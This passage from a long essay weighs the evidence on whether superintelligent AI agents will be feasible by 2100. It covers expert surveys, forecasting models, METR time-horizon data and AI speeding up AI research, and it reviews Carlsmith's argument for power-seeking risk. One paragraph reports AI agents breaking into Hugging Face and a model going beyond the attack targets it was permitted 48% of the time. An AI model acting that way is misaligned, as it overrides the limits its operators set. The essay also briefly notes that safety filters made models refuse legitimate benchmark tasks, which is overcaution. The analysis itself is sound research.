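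Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of every job than for the automation of every task. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before the question about jobs, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date than someone who thinks about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks (the HLMI question) assumed that nothing would disrupt science, but few people can have expected disruptions long enough to explain a gap of 69 years.

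Sarma and colleagues, whose review of AGI forecasts for the research organisation RAND appeared in 2026, say that full automation also requires economic deployment. That can't be the explanation unless respondents ignored their instructions, which told them to think about feasibility in both questions. (Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed and checked them.)

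The gap seems to come mostly from how the questions were framed, which suggests that many respondents have no settled opinion about the date. The changes over time are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date moved 19 years earlier for HLMI and 40 years earlier for full automation.

Critics have also wondered whether enthusiasts were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts paid participants, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so it is unlikely that enthusiasts drove the results, but few respondents had studied the question. According to Portfolio, researchers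 at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

### A panel and a forecasting site

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of its survey from April and May 2026. The paper defines AGI as a system on the market that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour.

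Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

This does not amount to an even chance of AGI by 2050, because the year applies only if the panel agrees before 2100:

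P(agreement by 2050) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(by 2050, given agreement before 2100) = 80% × 50% = 40%

The experts also gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it happens before 2100. Multiplying by 80% turns these into 20% and 60%. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

Even the 40% is only approximate, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 40% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, and their product is 40%. But the experts' probabilities for 2050 are 25%, 32% and about 86%, so their median is 32%.

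The question is also about what panelists will say. An expert might expect AGI in 2045 but expect people to argue for another ten years about whether it counts. Readers complained that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, confused forecasts of the panel's opinions with forecasts of events, and the institute corrected the wording.

This AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI in several ways. It doesn't have to do physical work, it can cost more than a person, and it can fail at a tenth of the tasks. One would expect it to come sooner, but the panel's dates are later than 2042. The panel's experts and the researchers who answered AI Impacts therefore disagree by more than the difference between their dates.

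Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. Grace and colleagues report that its median forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus settles its questions about "weak" and "strong" AGI by whether a system reaches certain capability thresholds, some of which involve robotics. It is easier to check whether a system has reached these thresholds than whether it does every task better than people, and the thresholds are probably easier to reach. A system could therefore reach them in 2031 even if HLMI took another ten years.

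### Models of what AI requires

Models break the question into parts that people can estimate separately. Cotra (2020), in a draft report for Open Philanthropy on "biological anchors", estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knows this, she used brains as a guide. If a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years or so. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10<sup>41</sup>. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, which were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain.

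She then projected how quickly hardware would get cheaper, algorithms would get more efficient and budgets would grow, to estimate when someone could afford enough computation. Suppose training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and the most anyone can now afford is 10<sup>24</sup>. The wait is 30 years if the affordable amount grows tenfold every five years, and 12 years if it grows tenfold every two.

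Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI was about 2052, and she put the probability of its arrival by 2100 at around 80%. Grace and colleagues note that by 2022 her own median had moved to 2040. Companies have since trained models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the results have not yet matched the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was too low on its own. The model mainly addresses when the hardware will be affordable, and it assumes that suitable algorithms will exist by then. That assumption would not satisfy someone who considers software the main bottleneck, as Chalmers did in 2010.

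Davidson (2021), in a report for the same funder on "semi-informative priors", tried to work out what someone should believe who knows hardly anything about AI except how long people have tried to build it. In the simplest version, each year since the field began in 1956 is a trial. Before any trials, the person gives the first one a chance of 1/*F*. Each failure lowers the estimate a little, so that after *n* failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*F* + *n*). The chance of failing in all of the next *k* years is then

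(*F* + *n* − 1)/(*F* + *n*) × (*F* + *n*)/(*F* + *n* + 1) × … = (*F* + *n* − 1)/(*F* + *n* + *k* − 1)

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of success is therefore *k*/(*F* + *n* + *k* − 1). At the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 80 years remained until the end of 2100.

| Chance given to the first year | Chance of AGI by 2100, as seen from the end of 2020 |
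|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 55% |
| 1 in 300 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |

Davidson favoured a figure of around 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research succeeds. He also tried versions that counted researchers' work or computation instead of years, and his central estimate for 2100 was about 20%. In the simple version that counts years, a figure of 1 in 300 means that six more years without AGI lower the probability from 18% to 17%, however much AI improves in that time. The model is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the technology, but few people interested in the question now know that little.

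Forecasts vary widely with the model used. Among the models that Grace and colleagues mention, one based on when people will emulate a brain has a median date of 2064, while one based on the number of insights still missing has a median after the year 3000.

More recent models start from the performance of AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the length of programming tasks that AI can complete to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites another update, which the project published in November 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But an AI that replaces programmers is still far from one that exceeds people at nearly everything, so these models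 also need assumptions about how much faster AI research would then go.

### A chain of ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) present the most detailed sceptical model in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and require it to be in use on a large scale. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

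| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
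| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is about 0.4%. Even if every condition had a probability of 90%, the product would be only 35%, and at 80% each it would be 11%. A forecaster who slightly underestimates each probability will therefore greatly underestimate the product.

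Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method like theirs is almost bound to give low odds. They say a sceptic should check for two mistakes. One is overlooking other routes to the same result, which would make a listed step unnecessary. The other is forgetting that success at one step can make the next more likely. If two steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But if whatever makes the first succeed also raises the second's chance to 90%, the chance of both is 45%.

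They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that they did adjust each estimate for the success of earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world with the right algorithms would build chip factories and power stations much faster than people do now. This answer is fair in principle, but it is hard to imagine a world where the first several conditions hold and then estimate the probability of the next. AI that learned faster than people could help to design robots and cheaper chips, and readers will disagree about whether the estimates of 60% and 16% allow enough for that.

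More importantly, many of the conditions are unnecessary for the feasibility premise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that even an expensive superhuman AGI would fall short of their standard. Building a single superintelligent agent would not require cheap robots, running costs as low as $25 an hour or a vast expansion of chip production. Dropping those three conditions raises the product of the probabilities from 0.4% to about 9%. The 9% is rough because each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and because superintelligence might need better algorithms than AGI does.

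Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI is possible and likely eventually, and they consider transformative AGI much more likely after 2043 than before. Several of the obstacles they list, such as a war that stops chip production, would be more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it, and the century has another 57 years after 2043. They make a strong case against expecting robots to do most jobs by 2043, but they give little reason to doubt that a superintelligent agent will be possible by 2100.

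### From human-level AI to superintelligence

None of these forecasts is about superintelligence, which is the subject of the feasibility premise. Unlike superintelligence, HLMI must be low-cost. It must also be able to do every task, not just intellectual ones, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey*. A machine that could outthink every scientist and general but could not install wiring in a house would not be HLMI. Superintelligence could therefore arrive before HLMI, though most forecasters seem to expect the opposite order.

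AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and 30 years later. The median answers in 2023 were 10% and 60%. In 2016, the median for 30 years was 50%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the corresponding medians were 10% and 75%. Its definition of HLMI was easier to satisfy, since a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical human. Respondents in both surveys thought that AI was unlikely to become vastly better than humans suddenly after HLMI, but would probably do so in less than a generation.

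These answers allow a rough estimate for superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, and a 60% chance that vastly better AI follows within 30 years, there is at least a 30% chance of such AI by 2072. The probability for 2100 should be higher, because HLMI could come after 2042 and vastly better AI could take more than 30 years to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, multiplied by the same 60%, gives a similar result of 36% by 2095.

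The question about full automation implies a lower probability of superintelligence by 2100. It puts an even chance on human-level AI by 2098. Arrival in that year would leave only two years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the median respondent gave just a 10% chance that two years would be enough. The chance that human-level AI arrives earlier raises that probability, but probably not enough to make superintelligence likely by 2100.

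These calculations combine medians from different people, and one of them applies an answer about HLMI to a different kind of AGI. None of the questions is about agents. The word "unaided" in the definition of HLMI implies some independence, but a machine could do any task on request without pursuing an outcome of its own. Carlsmith's 65% estimate for 2070 covers agents but not superintelligence.

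Few surveys ask directly when superintelligence will exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. About 21% expected it in six to ten years, 13% thought it might take more than 25, and 6% said that it already existed. Four people (3.9%) thought that AGI could not be achieved. The sample is small and may not represent the field, but it gives no sign that many researchers consider the premise false in principle. More than half of the respondents said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which makes a date hard to predict.

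### The record of earlier forecasts

Nobody can yet check the probabilities in AGI forecasts the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, along with tests that AI systems soon master and a lack of independent checks on influential models. People can test only the forecasts whose dates have passed, and many of those have failed, including Simon's for 1985.

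*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of them, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. The latest AI Impacts figure, 18 years, falls in the same range, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Muehlhauser's warning about biased collections also applies here.

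In the AI Impacts series, however, the expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years, which does not fit the pattern of a date that stays 20 years away. The passage of time explains only eight of those 27 years, so most of the change came from researchers revising their opinions. The new date may still be wrong, but the change suggests that respondents were reacting to what AI systems had started to do and not just repeating a comfortable number.

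Sarma and colleagues treat the shift toward earlier dates in surveys, markets and models as stronger evidence than a shift in any one of them. It is probably a little stronger, but the methods are less independent than they look. The people who answer surveys, those who bet on forecasting sites and those who choose the inputs for models all see the same new systems and read many of the same arguments. If they all overestimate a new chatbot, their dates will all be too early.

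Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), the well-known forecasters it covers generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, and between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier. A forecast therefore depends partly on the latest news when it is made.

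Forecasters' shorter-term predictions give some evidence of their accuracy. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. That order looked doubtful nine months later, when DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

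Researchers have also been too optimistic. Respondents to AI Impacts surveys after 2016 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey had also asked about, even though the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier. Anyone using these forecasts should therefore spread their probability over a wider range of years than the medians suggest, including years after 2100.

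## What present systems show

Chess programs are agents with superhuman skill at one task, so part of the feasibility premise has already come true. It is unclear how far present systems fall short of such skill in virtually all domains, and whether the methods used to build them can achieve it.

### How long an agent can work alone

An agent has to bring about outcomes reliably and autonomously, and METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put a number on this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time that people needed. The curve has roughly this form:

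P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. If *h* is five hours and *k* is about 0.86, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

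| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Released April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
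| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from a table METR (2026) published in January. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In the January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks has too few long ones. Of the 228 tasks it used in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and a small change in the fitted curve can move it by many hours.

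*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year requires between five and six doublings, which would take less than two years at that rate and a little over three at the older rate of one every seven months.

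Such a projection is weak evidence about ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. The task times come from people who were new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours, but might take an experienced colleague much less. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

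OpenAI estimates in the November 2026 instalment of *Research acceleration* that agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October thus did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, which suggests that the length of task agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

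The horizon is far shorter when the required success rate is raised to 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that it is about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that this gap is growing, because performance on real tasks improved more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts implied.

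This is strong evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over, and it weakens forecasts of superintelligence in 2027. It matters much less for whether superintelligence can be built by 2100, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about ten years even if each took two.

Persistence, the other part of agency, is less in doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company designed after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds for the public, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A system that looks for a forbidden way round an obstacle is "wanting" something in the behaviourist sense,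 at least for the length of a task. Astra's result suggests that engineers can restrain this tendency, not that the system lacks the ability.

### From high scores to superhuman breadth

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has nearly perfect scores on two tests that had been far beyond AI systems shortly before. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra, and Epoch reports 97.6% on its corrected set of 43 problems.

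These problems would take most mathematicians a very long time, if they could solve them at all, so Astra is superhuman at this kind of work by any ordinary standard. But each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The test does not measure the ability to choose questions worth asking or to develop a theory that other mathematicians find useful. OpenAI says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems. This is better evidence of research ability than the score, though "helped" does not specify how much of the work Astra did.

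ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of small, unfamiliar game-like environments by acting in them, without instructions. The best score when the test came out in March 2026 was about 0.5%. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

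The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher one may be more relevant to the feasibility premise, because an agent can include software around the model, and its builders would use the software that makes it work best. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so a perfect score shows that a system can do what people do in new situations of this kind, which is an important part of general intelligence, but not that it outperforms the best people.

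Nor can a pair of tests establish skill in virtually all domains. Test designers choose tasks that they can score, and developers then train systems on similar ones. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and reward a model for correct ones. It warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. (Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about benchmarks is related, but they expect that fresh tests will expose a complete inability.)

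Results on less tidy work support Epoch's warning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

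*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. The best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, adds that every model scored zero in law. Some low scores in other fields come from safety filters that made models refuse tasks, so 12% understates what the underlying systems could do. Even allowing for that, a system that fails most of these tasks is far from superintelligent.

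These failures do not refute the feasibility premise, just as low FrontierMath scores did not refute it in 2025. But Astra's two famous scores are evidence mainly about tasks with clear goals and quick feedback. Anyone who expects the same methods to produce superhuman lawyers, managers and diplomats needs another reason to think the improvement will extend to those jobs.

### AI that works on AI

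One such reason would be AI that improves AI, as in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. By late 2026 this was no longer purely hypothetical, and the two companies that publish the most about it had each tried to measure it.

OpenAI announced in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up. The help is also uneven. In the November figures, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing the software that runs finished models.

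According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's staff said that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, one specialist in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited an agent with important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

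In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret, because an AI could lead a quarter of the projects and contribute little to the important ones.

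METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

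Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also agreed that AI was speeding up research and that it was hard to say by how much.

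The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a far higher estimate from Anthropic employees. Those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were correct, it would be compatible with the company moving only twice as fast. For example, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

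There are also other explanations for the faster pace. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of the period, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check. OpenAI's researchers also use agents all day, but after August 2025 the company's internal version of a similar index rose at 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024.

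The evidence therefore supports some acceleration from AI at Anthropic, probably substantial, but not yet an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, generation after generation. A single doubling of the pace would only make progress faster, without making it keep accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet a bottleneck. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered in September, gives a somewhat slower projection, with some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both projections assume that the ability to do research grows along with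 the ability to do well-defined tasks, which is where METR's November results were weakest.

### Stalls and barriers

Progress could also slow down. The present rate depends on companies using far more computing power each year, which can't continue for long. If the largest AI data centre used one gigawatt and that figure doubled every year, after about 12 years a single site would need more electricity than the whole world now generates. Chip factories also take years to build. The supply of human-written text is limited, and models can learn from their own attempts at programming and mathematics only if there is a quick way to tell good attempts from bad ones. This kind of training also grew quickly from a small share of the companies' computing power, and once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

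METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. The conclusion also covers only 12 months of the century in question.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a more basic objection. The French publication Alliancy quoted him in September 2026 as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that predicting text teaches a system too little about how the physical world works, and that machines need to learn models of the world that they can plan with. The systems of 2026 weaken the strongest version of this objection, because they carry out plans over many hours and can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Companies also train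 them by trial and error and connect them to tools, so they do more than predict text. LeCun, who is among those looking for a different design, may still be right that one is necessary. If he is, the feasibility premise depends on somebody finding it by 2100.

A stall and a barrier have very different effects on the premise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a barrier common to all known methods blocks the way to superintelligent agents. If it does, they see a 20% chance that researchers will find a new method before 2100, and if it doesn't, a 90% chance that such agents will be feasible by then. Their credence in the premise is

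0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 90% = 69%

Suppose that all progress stops for ten years and then resumes as before. This delay would push past the 2100 deadline only those cases in which superintelligent agents would have become feasible in the 2090s. If these cases make up 4 percentage points of the 69, the credence falls to 65%, whereas discovering that the barrier is real would lower it to 20%. A ten-year stall would therefore have little effect on a forecast for 2100, though it would badly undermine a prediction of superintelligence in 2030.

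In practice it is difficult to tell the two apart while they are happening. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Somebody who watched only that number might have decided that language models had reached their limit. Meanwhile the models improved a great deal through later stages of training, and from GPT-5.3 onwards the pretraining measure began to improve again too. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact of measurement.)

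Judgement is the most plausible barrier to building superintelligent agents, because the most successful training methods need answers that a computer can check. Nobody has shown how to train a model to choose good research questions when it may take years to learn whether a choice was right. But people learn to make such choices without an automatic checker, from a modest number of examples and their colleagues' opinions, so at least one way of learning judgement exists. Benchmarks from 2026 cannot show whether engineers can find it, or something that works as well, before the end of the century, because that depends on future research.

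## Why the premise is taken as given

Authors who rely on the feasibility premise often discuss it in a page or less, even though it is very uncertain. They have several reasons, some of them good, but these reasons support weaker conclusions than a reader might think.

### Where published arguments put it

Carlsmith argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

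| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
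| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%.

Carlsmith spends less than one of about 50 pages on the probability that APS systems will be feasible. His 65% estimate comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not set out, and he invites readers who disagree to use another number. He also cites three forecasts as evidence. Cotra's model gave transformative AI a probability of more than 65% by 2070. Metaculus gave a 54% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040. AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a probability of more than 30% or more than 50% by 2066, depending on the wording. He puts little weight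 on the survey because of that inconsistency. None of the three forecasts is about APS systems, which could come sooner.

The imbalance is reasonable because certainty about feasibility would raise Carlsmith's total only slightly. His other five probabilities multiply to about 8%, so a reader who was certain that APS systems would be feasible would raise the total from 5% to 8%. Certainty about the third premise, the difficulty of building safe systems, would raise it to about 13%. An author who wants to know whether the risk is much higher than 5% should therefore spend more time on that premise than on feasibility. But strong enough doubts about feasibility can bring the total arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of feasibility is 10%, the total is 0.8%, and if it is 1%, the total is less than 0.1%.

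Carlsmith remarks that his main arguments do not need a particular date, but the date does affect how much we can learn about future risks from present systems. APS systems that arrive in 2035 will probably have a lot in common with the language models of the 2020s, and experiments on those models will be relevant, but systems that arrive in 2095 may work quite differently. So even the premises about safety depend partly on when such systems become feasible.

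In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival, and "destroy" includes cases in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. They call each way a premise could fail a "survival story". In a technical plateau, the science is too difficult for anyone ever to build such systems. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, people may still survive because the systems' goals do not lead them to destroy humanity (alignment), or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

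This arrangement puts the burden of proof on people who are not worried, who must say which story they expect and why. Someone who doubts the feasibility premise can no longer just call it speculative, because predicting a permanent technical plateau is also speculative.

### The case for and against a technical plateau

Cappelen and colleagues give three arguments for a technical plateau. The first is that intelligence has no single scale, so "superintelligence" may not mean anything. The second is that making language models larger will not teach them to plan, so AGI will require a fundamentally new design. The third is that human-written data will run out and models will not learn well from model-generated data.

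Cappelen and colleagues respond to these doubts by arguing that AI could improve AI until it is superintelligent, and that language models have improved predictably with computing power while gaining new abilities. They also argue that AI may not need to be superintelligent to threaten humanity, since millions of human-level systems could do so if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They say the doubts about planning and data may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

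That last reply works for their argument, which covers a few thousand years, but not for the feasibility premise, which covers only this century. If a new design takes 150 years to find, there is no technical plateau in their sense, but the feasibility premise is false. It would also be false if AI stopped at the human level, although millions of such systems might still be dangerous. Their first premise therefore requires much less of the technology than the feasibility premise does. But it also requires that people actually build the technology, so a ban would make it false even if the technology were feasible.

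Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying together the probability that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people.

| Chance that the story saves humanity, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
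| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
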